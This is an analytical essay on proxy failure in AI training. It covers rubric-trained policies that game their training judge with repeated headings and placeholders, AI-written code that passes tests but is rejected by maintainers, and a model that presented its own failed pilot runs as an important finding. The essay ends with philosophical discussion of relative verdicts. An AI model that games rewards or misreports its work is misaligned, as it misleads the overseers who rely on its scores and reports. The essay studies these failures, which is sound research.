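As a remedy, Yang and colleagues leave out a random selection of criteria at each training step. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored with the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a summary, then raises the score only at steps that include that criterion. The table gives the average gold score between steps 400 and 600.

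| Policy size | Subject | Full rubric | About 30% left out | About 50% left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | Medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | Medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest gains, 3.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science, come mostly from a slower decline rather than a higher peak. With half the criteria left out, the largest policy peaked at 31.5 percent in medicine and 69.8 percent in science, compared with 31.2 and 67.5 percent with the full rubric. In science it still lost 16.4 points after its peak, compared with 21.5 with the full rubric. A developer who saved the best checkpoint could get most of the benefit without the remedy, but would have to pay to run the gold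 judge during training to find that checkpoint.

The medical gains are also uncertain, because nearly every figure in the table comes from a single training run. Yang and colleagues repeated only one setting, the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with half the criteria left out. One run produced the 3.0-point gain, but the other averaged 23.1, no better than the full rubric. The science gains are more convincing because they are larger and appear at every size.

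A variant of the remedy puts similarly worded criteria into groups and leaves out whole groups, so that a near-duplicate of an omitted criterion can't keep rewarding the same trick. It raised the gold score by a reported further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain again comes from the 4-billion-parameter medical policy and uses the worse of the two earlier runs as its baseline. Neither run of the variant scored higher than the better earlier run.

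### Reading the direction but not the size

Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in their gold judge wouldn't matter, though they don't claim that the judge is free of bias. A fixed bias would move the whole gold curve up or down by the same amount, so it couldn't make the gold score fall while the proxy score rises. They therefore treat the diverging curves as their evidence of hacking and say that they never interpret the size of the gap.

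The two curves are enough to show that the proxy failed against the gold judge. This argument is needed to show that the answers also got worse by some other standard, such as true quality or the verdicts of careful physicians.

As far as it goes, the argument is sound, and it covers more than a constant offset. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out what happens when a judge makes mistakes at fixed rates. Let sensitivity be the share of good answers that the judge passes and specificity the share of bad answers that it fails. Then

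judged pass rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true pass rate + (1 − specificity).

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 makes a true pass rate of 30 percent look like 48 percent, and a true rate of 50 percent look like 60 percent. The bias shrinks from 18 points to 10, so an improvement of 20 points looks like one of 12. The judged rate still rises whenever the true rate does, as long as sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. The gap between two judges' pass rates can also change while each judge's error rates stay the same, which is a reason not to interpret the gap.

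Yang and colleagues compare gaps between training runs and count a smaller gap as weaker evidence of hacking. A constant offset would cancel out of this comparison, but the effect of fixed error rates would cancel only if the runs had the same true pass rate. The comparisons of gold scores are therefore safer evidence for the remedy than the comparisons of gaps.

The argument fails if the bias changes as the policy changes. Suppose the reference judge gives lower scores to answers full of headings and bullet points, and the training judge gives them higher scores. The reference score is the quality careful readers would find, minus 30 points times the share of answers in this format. The proxy score, from the training judge, is the same quality plus 20 points times that share.

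| Checkpoint | Quality to careful readers | Share in the format | Proxy | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10% | 42 | 37 |
| 2 | 46 | 20% | 50 | 40 |
| 3 | 50 | 60% | 62 | 32 |
| 4 | 52 | 90% | 70 | 25 |

The proxy score rises throughout, while the reference score peaks at checkpoint 2 and then falls, much like the curves that Yang and colleagues report. The reference score falls even though the answers keep improving for careful readers, because between checkpoints 2 and 3 the penalty grows by 12 points and quality by only 4. With a penalty of 5 points instead of 30, the reference score would have risen at every checkpoint. A bias produces a false downturn only if it grows faster than quality, which is most likely late in training, when quality improves slowly and style may still be changing quickly.

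A changing bias in the reference judge can also hide a real loss in quality. If the judge added 30 points to each response that used the format, and average quality fell from 50 to 40 while the share of responses using the format rose from 20 to 90 percent, the judge's average score would rise from 56 to 67.

Real judges have biases of this sort. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports style biases ranging from 0.10 to 0.76 on its scale, and a length bias that differs between families of judge models. The CHERRL testbed, designed by Wang and colleagues, likewise models a judge's score as quality plus a bias that depends on the answer.

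Such a bias can be large enough to reverse a comparison. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two AI judges mark two models' answers to biology exam questions with known correct answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judges' raw marks put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, because both judges were much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Fiedler compared two different models rather than two stages in one model's training, but a policy that now writes answers nearly three times as long may differ from its earlier version about as much as two models differ from each other.

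*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides direct evidence that training changes how much judges disagree. When both judges graded the untrained model, a judge from the same family as the training judge accepted 27.5 percent of all the physicians' positive criteria while DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected them. After rubric training, the figure was between 44 and 46 percent. The bias of at least one judge must have changed. It is more likely to be the judge related to the training judge, since the policy had learned to satisfy the training judge, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which judge's bias changed.

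Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their claims would not hold if a bias depended on the policy's answers, and they add two further checks. In one, they examine individual criteria at step 600. On the medical questions, the training judge accepted 87.7 percent of criteria for the policy trained on full rubrics, while the gold judge accepted 48.7 percent. Leaving out half the criteria during training raised the gold judge's rate to 52.3 percent. In science, the improvement was largest on criteria that require substance. The share that passed rose from 41.9 to 55.9 percent for criteria about comparisons, but only from 59.5 to 63.4 percent for criteria about examples.

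This pattern suggests that answers from the policy trained on full rubrics had lost substance, and had not merely taken on a style that the gold judge scores lower. The evidence is not conclusive, because these verdicts also came from the gold judge. A judge that misses points buried in a long, repetitive answer might also fail that answer most often on the criteria that require substance.

The other check is to examine the answers. Late in training, the policy trained on full rubrics wrote mostly repeated headings and lists of placeholders, and in science all its answers ran to the length limit. Its word choice had also become more predictable than that of the policies trained on reduced rubrics, but this is weak evidence of a decline, since a policy that always gave the best answer would be predictable too. The placeholders are much better evidence, because a reader can recognize them as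 a failure without trusting the gold judge. They make a real decline in science very likely. The medical decline was only about three points, which a modest change in the gold judge's bias could explain.

Fiedler recommends measuring a judge's error rates separately for each model under comparison. In a training run, people would grade answers from an early and a late checkpoint to test whether the gold judge has the same error rates on both. If it did, the fixed-bias argument would apply, and a fall in the gold score would be good evidence that the answers had also got worse by the human graders' standard.

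## Human reviewers as the reference for AI-written code

An open-source project's *maintainers* decide which proposed changes to accept and have to look after the code afterwards, whereas people who grade answers for an experiment rarely have to use them. Most benchmarks for AI coding agents rely on automated tests instead, because tests are easy to run and need no reviewer. AI developers also use automatically checked results as rewards in training. This section therefore treats test results as the proxy and a person who decides whether to accept the change as the reference.

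### Passing the tests without being ready to merge

In August 2025, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, compared automated tests with human review of AI-written code. Its *Research Update* covers 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the tests, written by the developers who originally did the work. The agent's code passed all the tests 38 percent of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR staff reviewed 15 attempts by hand and found none ready to merge.

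| Problem | Failed the tests (11 attempts) | Passed the tests (4 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Only four of the reviewed attempts had passed the tests, which is a small sample for a general claim. If half of all such attempts were ready to merge, a sample of four would still contain no ready ones about one time in 16. The reviewers did not maintain either project, so their verdicts are estimates of what a maintainer would decide. Some of the attempts judged "not ready" were also close to ready. The reviewers guessed that the four attempts needed an average of 26 minutes of further work, while the original developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task.

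### A baseline of 68 percent

In March 2026, METR published a larger study with real maintainers. Its tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from Python projects that counts a change as correct if it passes the tests. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nobody told them which changes came from an AI.

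The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had merged years before. All of these pass the tests, but the maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them. METR attributes the shortfall to noise in the reviews and divides every acceptance rate by 0.68 to correct for it. If a model writes changes for 100 issues, and 70 changes pass the tests but maintainers accept 34, the correction raises the acceptance rate from 34 percent to 50 percent. The gap between the test pass rate and the acceptance rate then shrinks from 36 percentage points to 20.

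Rescaling reduces the average gap across the five models from 34.9 points to 24.2. These figures imply that about 58 percent of the changes passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23 percent, or 33 percent after rescaling.

A rescaled score of 50 can mean that maintainers accept a model's changes half as often as human-written ones, if they hold both to the same standard. Reading it as the share of the model's changes that are acceptable requires the stronger assumptions that all 47 human-written changes deserved acceptance, that maintainers reject good AI-written changes exactly as often as good human-written ones, and that they never accept a bad change. The next table relaxes these assumptions one at a time for the model with 34 accepted changes.

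| Assumption about the maintainers | Acceptable changes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| They accept 68% of acceptable changes and no others | 50 |
| They also accept 10% of the unacceptable changes they review | 47 |
| They accept only 50% of acceptable AI-written changes | 68 |
| A fifth of the human-written changes were unacceptable, so they accept 85% of acceptable ones | 40 |

The third row could well apply. The human-written changes had already been reviewed and revised, while the models had a single attempt, so even the models' good changes may have had more small flaws for a maintainer to object to. The last row could apply if the projects' standards have risen since they merged the human-written changes.

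None of this is likely to remove the gap. For inconsistency to explain all of it, the maintainers would have had to accept only 39 percent of good AI-written changes but 68 percent of good human-written ones, without being told which were which. The baseline is also uncertain because it is based on only 47 changes. Its 95 percent interval runs from roughly 55 to 80 percent, which would put the gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's published standard error of 2.7 points does not include this uncertainty.

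The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes also count against a purely stylistic explanation. They rejected many changes for poor code quality, but rejected others for breaking something else or not fixing the problem. METR got very similar results with a more lenient criterion, which counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80 percent of the way to being mergeable.

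### Tests that reject correct code

METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every change that failed the tests. The study could therefore measure how far the unscaled acceptance rate fell below the test score, but could not have found it to be higher. To check this assumption, METR had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed. They found valid changes for only one of the 27 issues involved, and correcting for this made little difference.

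OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports many more problems with the same benchmark. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent), or 16 percent of the whole benchmark. In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the task description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. For example, a task about a missing root in a mathematical function came with tests for two other bugs.

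The two findings are less contradictory than they look. OpenAI checked whether the tests could reject a correct solution, and it chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests should be most common. METR checked whether the tests had rejected a change that a maintainer wanted, in a small, non-random sample.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then retracted the recommendation after auditing that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, and others have tests so thin that an incomplete fix can pass. Human reviewers considered thin tests the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, while AI agents supervised by humans put the figure at 4.1 percent. The pass rate of leading models had reached 80.3 percent. If 30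 percent of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Suppose that 60 of 100 changes pass the tests, and that a maintainer would accept 40 of those and 10 of the changes that fail. The pass rate is only 10 points higher than the acceptance rate, but the tests and the maintainer disagree about 30 changes, so a developer who used the tests to decide which changes to submit would be wrong 30% of the time.

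### Current models against written standards

Maintainers don't have time to review every attempt by every new model, so Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has them write down their standards instead. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers spend more than 40 hours on each task and divide their criteria into blockers, which would stop them from merging a change, and less serious marks of quality. Automated tests, scripts and a language model then apply the criteria. Each task's author looks for loopholes by trying to get a bad solution past the criteria, and also checks that the criteria don't reject a good solution that differs from the standard one.

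Code that works perfectly can still fail the criteria. In one task, the agent had to send all warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, so no test of the program's current behavior could have detected the problem. But the code would split the warning if someone later changed where the function sends its messages. The maintainer had made this a blocker.

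Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks and 43 percent more blockers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 percent at launch and GPT-6 Astra 42.8, well ahead of Grok 4.7 at 28.6. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and one that passes every blocker can still lose points on lesser criteria. The scores are therefore not acceptance rates, and Opus 5.5 must have cleared every blocker on at least 45.5 percent of its attempts.

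Models with similar scores on FrontierCode 1.1 can have very different scores on 2.0. SWE-2 was 3.3 points behind GPT-6 Astra on 1.1 and is 18.9 points behind on 2.0. The tasks changed along with the criteria, so stricter standards may not fully explain the wider gap. Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them, which also makes the benchmark harder for outsiders to check. Epoch AI, an independent research group, reviewed the earlier version in *FrontierCode 1.1* and gave the verdict "Not enough info".

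Epoch AI ran a broader comparison on its own work, including coding, data analysis, research planning and graphic design. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) graded six models by the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and none met it on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did perform at a contractor's level when analyzing a data center.

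Work that scores 65 percent here meets 65 percent of the requirements, but Epoch would still send it back. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra set an output limit too low in a pilot experiment, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. One such mistake can make a report unusable even if it meets most of the listed criteria.

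The choice of tasks also affects the result. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task from that round because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes tasks once models can do them, models will keep failing the tasks that remain, however much they improve.

### A gap and a gap caused by optimization

These studies show that test results and human judgments differed on the work of particular models at a particular time, but not that optimizing for tests caused the difference. The tests never covered documentation, for instance, so a programmer who had never seen a test suite could write undocumented code that passes. In METR's 2025 study, poor documentation and missing tests were about as common in failed attempts as in passing ones. Only four attempts passed, so this is weak evidence, but it fits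 an agent that neglected documentation and tests throughout better than one that sacrificed them in order to pass.

The averages from METR's 2026 study suggest that a little optimization for the tests would help. If a developer discards every change that fails the tests, the test score of the remaining changes rises from 58 to 100 percent. If maintainers would have rejected the discarded changes, as METR assumes, the acceptance rate for the remaining changes rises from 23 to about 39 percent before rescaling. The gap between test score and acceptance rate grows from 35 points to 61, even though the maintainers are getting better work. This filter applies only about 0.55 nats of optimization pressure, so the result is weak evidence about a model trained on test results for thousands of steps.

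Comparing older models with newer ones is a poor substitute for following one model through training. METR found that the rescaled gap grew by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5, and regards this as weak evidence. When it included only models that were the best available when released, the estimate fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, one of the three projects, the estimated gap shrank over time.

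The gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance would grow as models passed more tests, even if the quality of test-passing changes stayed the same. After rescaling, maintainers accepted about 58 percent of the changes that passed, so the gap was about 42 percent of the test score. The oldest model passed the tests on 30 of the 95 issues and the newest on 63. At a constant acceptance rate, the gap would have grown from about 13 to 28 percentage points, slightly more than METR's trend implies for the roughly 15 months between the two releases. A fall in the share of test-passing changes that maintainers accept would be a better sign of trouble.

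The models' training data may also have included the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of SWE-bench Verified tasks or their solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the tests required and roughly which later release of the software had introduced it. Memorization raises test scores whether or not anyone has trained the model to pass tests. It may also raise the maintainers' scores, since a model that has memorized the original change can submit something close to what the project merged.

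Researchers could study what optimization does by training one model on rewards from tests, saving it at regular intervals, and having maintainers review each saved version's changes for the same issues without knowing which version wrote them. Training a second copy for equally long on a different reward would help separate the effect of the tests from the effect of further training. Yang and colleagues tracked their policies through training in this way, but used an AI judge as the reference. METR had a better reference for this purpose, but did not have a series of saved versions from one training run.

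### Why an inconsistent maintainer still decides

A maintainer who rejects a third of the changes that the project once merged still decides what goes into the project, although people would replace a thermometer that gave a different reading a third of the time. If a change is poorly documented or hard to follow, the maintainer will also be the one trying to repair it two years later. Contributors therefore have a practical reason to care about the verdict, whether or not a second review would have reached the same one.

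Inconsistent verdicts matter more when they are used as evidence about a model. A single rejection may reflect the reviewer's mood. An average over hundreds of changes is some evidence of what the project would accept, but a different set of maintainers might give a different average. In its study, METR divided the scikit-learn changes between two maintainers, so nobody knows how often they would have disagreed on the same change.

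The studies also rely on the authority of reviewers who mostly were not making real decisions. METR's maintainers made hypothetical decisions about old issues, for an hourly wage, and would never have to maintain the code. They lacked the usual automated checks, and METR told them to ignore whether a change included adequate tests, which made the task easier for the models. FrontierCode is even further from a real decision because its maintainers set the criteria but do not see each change. Epoch comes closer because it judges work of a kind it needs and has handed over part of a task when it was satisfied.

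Maintainers have authority over a project but can still be wrong about its code. In 80 percent of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged. Reviewers often found that the merged versions mishandled unusual cases, and an AI agent found a security vulnerability in one. The maintainers of that project were entitled to merge the change, but presumably would not have if they had known about the vulnerability. METR adds that many software projects need less documentation and testing than the ones it studied, and that maintainers' standards may shift as AI agents write and review more of the code. A contributor can dispute a rejection on any of these grounds, or publish a separate version of the project, but the change stays out of the original until a maintainer agrees to merge it.

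## What normative force a relative verdict keeps

Most reference evaluators can't enforce their verdicts the way a maintainer can by rejecting a change to a project. If a panel of AI judges gives a later checkpoint lower scores, the scores have no effect until a developer treats them as a reason to act. Whether the developer should do so depends on how strong a claim it is to say that a proxy failed by reference r.

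The weakest claim is that the proxy score rose and the score from the reference evaluator r fell (a *classification*). A stronger claim is that anyone who intends to go by r has a reason to stop training or return to an earlier checkpoint (a *conditional reason*). The strongest is that the outcome is bad, whatever anyone thinks of r (an *unconditional judgment*).

A relativized definition is enough to support the classification. Someone who thinks r is a ridiculous standard still has to accept that the score under r fell, if it was calculated correctly.

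The conditional reason depends on further premises. In the invented example with three checkpoints, reference A's scores were 40, 55 and 45. A developer who means to go by A has a reason to prefer checkpoint 2 to checkpoint 3, because people with a goal have some reason to do what serves it. A reason to stop training also requires a forecast, since a fourth checkpoint might score 70. Other considerations, such as the effort of going back, can still outweigh such reasons.

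The unconditional judgment follows only with a further premise, such as that outcomes really are worse when A gives them lower scores, and a relativized definition includes no such premise. The word "failure" makes this omission easy to miss because people normally use it for something bad.

Defining failure by a true objective doesn't guarantee an unconditional judgment either. Suppose a gang trains a model to defraud pensioners and rewards it for the number of replies it gets. The model learns to attract replies from people who never pay, and the gang's income falls. The proxy has failed by the gang's true objective, but nobody else has a reason to regret it. The usual definition supports an unconditional judgment only if the true objective is what is really valuable, not just what somebody wants.

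### Standards that apply and standards that give reasons

A similar problem arises about rules in moral philosophy. Philippa Foot's *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972) compares different uses of the word "should". Someone who tells a traveler that he should take a certain train, believing he is going home, has to withdraw the advice if he is going somewhere else. But a club secretary who tells a member that he should not bring ladies into the smoking room doesn't have to withdraw the statement on learning that the member is resigning tomorrow and doesn't care what the club thinks of him. The rule still applies to him, although he may have no reason to obey it.

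Neither Foot nor the later philosophers who drew related distinctions were writing about proxies, and they might not accept applying their ideas to proxy failure. But the comparison is close. Like the club rule, the classification holds whatever the developer wants. The conditional reason is like the advice about the train, because it lapses if the developer does not intend to go by r.

A conditional reason need not be weak or selfish. Foot argues that morality itself may give reasons only to people who care about certain ends, such as other people's good, and points out that people will work hard for liberty and justice. In Foot's view, someone who sees no reason to obey moral rules can be accused of villainy but not of inconsistency.

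McPherson (2010), in *Against Quietist Normative Realism*, calls a standard *formally normative* if it is possible to act incorrectly by it. Chess meets this condition, as does "schmess", an invented game that differs from chess only in allowing knights to move diagonally. McPherson also invents "schmeasons", a standard for action by which people have more schmeason to do something the more net suffering it would cause. Kind people regularly violate this standard. Almost everyone thinks that reasons have an authority over what to do that schmeasons lack, and McPherson calls this authority *robust* normativity.

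Every reference evaluator sets a formal standard. A developer could build a medical judge that gives the highest marks to the answers most harmful to patients. A proxy could fail against this judge in the same sense as against a panel of careful physicians, and a relativized definition gives no reason to take one failure more seriously than the other.

The harmful judge is wrong by the physicians' standard, but that doesn't give their standard more authority, since the physicians are also wrong by the judge's standard. McPherson makes the same point about reasons. Treating schmeasons as reasons is a mistake by the standard of reasons, but moving a knight diagonally is equally a mistake by the standard of chess, and chess has no special authority. McPherson concludes that something outside a standard has to explain its authority.

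Using a score to check another does not by itself give it authority over the score it checks. McPherson discusses T. M. Scanlon's objection to the theory that reasons for action come from second-order desires, which are desires about other desires. Scanlon asks how a mere difference in what a desire is about could give it authority over other desires. A developer who adds a second judge to check the first faces the same question, because checking the first judge doesn't make the second a better guide.

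McPherson and Plunkett (2024) report that some philosophers deny that there are any authoritative facts about what to do, and others doubt that the idea makes sense. If either group is right, nobody can make an unconditional judgment of the robust kind about proxies or anything else, so a relativized definition loses nothing by leaving it out.

### What "ought" means when it depends on an end

Even without robust authority, people can say what someone ought to do for the sake of a particular end. Finlay argues in *Confusion of Tongues* (2014) that words such as "ought", "good" and "reason" always relate to an end, and that we can define them without using other normative words. *Oughts and Ends* (Finlay 2009) gives the example "In order to evade arrest, Max ought to mingle with the crowd." Chrisman explains in a review of *Confusion of Tongues* that, on this analysis, the sentence means that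 if Max evades arrest, he is more likely to have mingled with the crowd than to have taken any relevant alternative. "Must" would mean that, if he evades arrest, the probability that he mingled with the crowd is 1.

Suppose a developer whose reference score is falling can go back to the best checkpoint, retrain the proxy on fresh labels, or continue unchanged. Each action is equally likely beforehand, and their chances of producing a final reference score of at least 55 are 100, 60 and 20 percent. If we then learn only that the final score was at least 55, the probabilities of the three actions are 56, 33 and 11 percent. By this analysis, the developer ought to go back in order to reach 55, but it isn't true that they must.

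The end can be any possible outcome. Gregory (2015), in another review of *Confusion of Tongues*, notes that it need not be anyone's goal. So it can also be true that, in order to satisfy the harmful medical judge, a developer ought to train on poisonous advice. Such a statement gives a particular developer a reason only if they have that end or some further reason to adopt it.

Having an end doesn't settle what someone ought to do, either. If Max ought to mingle with the crowd simply because he intends to evade arrest, then, as Finlay observes, intending to poison one's children would justify taking the means to do it. Some philosophers try to avoid this conclusion by saying that Max ought to take the means only if he ought to have the end. Others say that he ought not to have the end while refusing to take the means, and that he can comply by giving up the end. Finlay keeps the words "in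 order to evade arrest" in the claim about what Max ought to do, so no unqualified "ought" follows.

All three proposals limit what a developer can conclude from having chosen a reference. On the first, the developer has to show that they ought to use r. On the second, they could respond to a bad verdict by stopping training or by dropping r, and either response would be equally consistent. On Finlay's, the verdict remains advice about how to do well by r's standard. A developer deciding whether to stop training therefore also has to ask whether using r is a good idea.

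Relative verdicts can still sound like plain criticism, and an example from Gregory helps explain why. Someone in a library is kicking a photocopier, and a bystander remarks, "To make it scan, you have to log in first." The sentence describes how the machine works, but the bystander is using it to recommend logging in. Among developers who already use the same reference, a report of proxy failure works as criticism in the same way.

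Leaving the end unstated can also put pressure on a listener. As Chrisman recounts Finlay's view, people may tell Max "You ought to turn yourself in" even though they know he wants to escape. They speak as if he shared their end, which presses him to adopt it. A researcher who writes that a policy "got worse", without adding "by the gold model", may put similar pressure on readers, perhaps unintentionally.

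Gregory objects that this account explains what people do with normative language better than it explains how they think. A developer deciding alone whether to stop a training run has nobody to put pressure on. If stopping would serve reference A and continuing would serve reference B, the developer can know both facts and still not know what to do. Gregory suggests that oughts which don't depend on a person's ends have a distinctive role in ending deliberation, and that Finlay doesn't address this role.

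Chrisman raises a different problem, about what people ought to do for its own sake. On Finlay's analysis, "Max ought to count blades of grass for its own sake" seems to be true, because it is certain that Max counts blades of grass if he counts blades of grass. By the same reasoning, it would be true that developers ought to raise any reference score for its own sake. Chrisman suggests that Finlay could treat disputes about such claims as conflicts of preference. If so, a dispute over which reference to use would also be a conflict of preference, unless the people involved shared a further end that could settle it.

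In *Defining Normativity*, Finlay (2019) accepts that his 2014 book was not sensitive enough to the ambiguity of the word "normativity". That ambiguity also matters for relative verdicts. They are normative in the formal sense, since a policy can do better or worse by the reference evaluator r, but this doesn't show that they have authority over what anyone should do.

### Comparing models of a person's values

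In *Reducing Goodhart*, Steiner arrives at relative verdicts through the practical problem of how an AI could learn what people value. In the usual picture, which Steiner calls "Absolute Goodhart", people have a fixed set of True Values and the AI learns an approximation of them. Optimizing the approximation then drives the world into states where the two diverge.

Steiner objects that nobody can simply read a person's values off their brain or behavior. Anyone who tries to infer them has to decide what counts as the person, what to do when the person says different things at different times, and how to extend their preferences to unfamiliar situations. Even everyday remarks rely on different models. "I like dancing" is about a way to spend part of a day, while "I like the taste of sugar" is about a sensation that lasts a few seconds. Different choices of model can lead to different values,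 and Steiner denies that any choice is uniquely correct.

The alternative, "Relative Goodhart", replaces the proxy with one model of a person's values and the True Values with other reasonable models. These are especially the models that seem obvious when people talk about what they want. Failure occurs when optimizing for one model makes it diverge from the others, so this is a relativized definition with several references. Steiner sees an advantage in it because people can examine all the models, whereas nobody can look up the True Values.

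Steiner lists three ways an AI could behave badly on this picture. It might model people in a way they would object to. It might settle conflicts between these models in a way people would object to, for instance by concluding that someone who likes both sugar and dancing should stay at home and eat sugar forever. Or it might push the world into a state where the models conflict so much that it no longer makes sense to attribute preferences to people.

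To avoid the last of these, Steiner recommends caution wherever models disagree. Suppose an AI uses ten models of someone's taste in food to plan a meal. Nine of them rate a strange dish at 2 out of 10, and the tenth rates it at 1,000. The average is 101.8, so the AI would choose the dish over an ordinary meal that all ten models rate at 8 if it went by averages, but not if it went by the lowest rating.

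Steiner argues that this caution would make no sense if one of the models were the true one and we didn't know which, because averaging would then be right. This seems too strong. People who believe in a true rating can also distrust the 1,000, because they think a rating so far off the scale is more likely to be a fault in the model than a discovery about food. They would give that model very little weight and also choose the ordinary meal.

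If no model is uniquely correct, we need some other basis for preferring some models over others. Steiner bases this choice on *meta-preferences*, which include preferences about how one wants to be modeled. For example, a smoker might want others to treat the craving for cigarettes as an addiction and not as a real preference. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner maintains that it is fine for people to have such preferences about how an AI thinks of them, even if they can't give a deep reason for them. Steiner also accepts that the idea is circular. An AI has to model people somehow to find out how they want to be modeled, so the result can depend on how it models them at the start.

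Meta-preferences can supply the condition on which a reason depends. A developer who wants to serve the smoker has a reason to use a model that the smoker accepts, and to stop optimizing when it makes things worse according to that model. But the smoker's meta-preferences don't give this reason to someone with no interest in serving the smoker, such as a cigarette company.

### When talk of true values does no harm

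Steiner concedes that most familiar examples of Goodhart's law are "well-handled" by assuming that people have True Values. In one example, trainers rewarded dolphins for each piece of trash they brought out of a pool, and the dolphins learned to tear the trash into smaller pieces. On any sensible model of the trainers, they wanted a clean pool and were wrong about what the dolphins would do.

Unconditional language is usually harmless in these cases because, when every reference that anyone would seriously propose gives the same verdict, everyone involved has the conditional reason. The policy that filled its answers with repeated headings and placeholders is a similar case. The condition matters in disputes like the one over medical answers, which the same judges preferred with a rubric and rejected without it.

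A commenter on the sequence defended the usual picture differently, arguing that arguments from Goodhart's law are best understood as impossibility results. Assuming that true values exist gives an AI that tries to learn them its best case. If learning them goes wrong even then, it will go no better, and perhaps worse, if true values don't exist. The commenter also thought Steiner had shown that values are hard to infer, not that there are none. Steiner answered that the main target was the habit of judging an AI against a unique utility function, and that the big question was how to describe misalignment without one.

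An argument from the best case carries over to worse cases only if its conclusion still makes sense in them. For example, a bridge that would collapse under one truck would also collapse under two. But "the outcome will be bad by the true values" has no meaning if there are no true values, so the argument has to be restated for a chosen reference. The theorems discussed earlier allow this because they hold for any reference that satisfies their premises.

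The restated argument supports the reader's suspicion that the problem could get worse. As shown earlier, an informative proxy can't be unhackable over all stochastic policies against two references that disagree about which policies are better. This makes the problem harder for an AI that has to satisfy every reasonable reference. But Steiner hopes only to land "somewhere in the fuzzy blob" of values that one could attribute to us, which is easier to hit than a single point. The difficulty therefore depends on whether an acceptable outcome has to do well by all the reasonable models or just one. Steiner's caution about disagreement suggests a requirement closer to all of them.

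### A reference that reverses the verdict

Steiner compares only reasonable models, but a relativized definition allows any function to be the reference. *The reverse Goodhart problem*, a post by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, shows how to reverse a verdict. It starts with a proxy U and a goal V that roughly agree in familiar circumstances, then defines a second goal as 2U − V. Wherever V falls below U, the second goal exceeds U by the same amount.

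Applied to the proxy and reference A in the three-checkpoint example, the recipe gives these scores.

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy (U) | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Reference A (V) | 40 | 55 | 45 |
| Mirror reference (2U − V) | 40 | 65 | 115 |

Between checkpoints 2 and 3, the proxy gains 20 points, reference A loses 10 and the mirror reference gains 50. A developer who used the mirror reference would conclude that the model had improved even more than its proxy score had. The formula doesn't favor either reference, because applying it to the mirror reference gives reference A again.

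Armstrong concludes that anyone who expects optimization to harm human values must know something particular about those values, since optimization doesn't harm every goal. Some ordinary goals may even improve faster than their proxies, for example when someone cares about average welfare but uses the welfare of the worst-off person as a proxy.

Once someone has fixed the reference, the scores determine the classification, so a relative verdict means something even if every verdict has some reference that supports it. In the same way, a sufficiently odd comparison group could make a man count as tall or short, yet it is a plain fact that he is taller than most jockeys. The mirror reference therefore doesn't prove that relative verdicts are empty, as critics could claim, but it does show that a classification is poor advice unless there is some reason to go by that reference.

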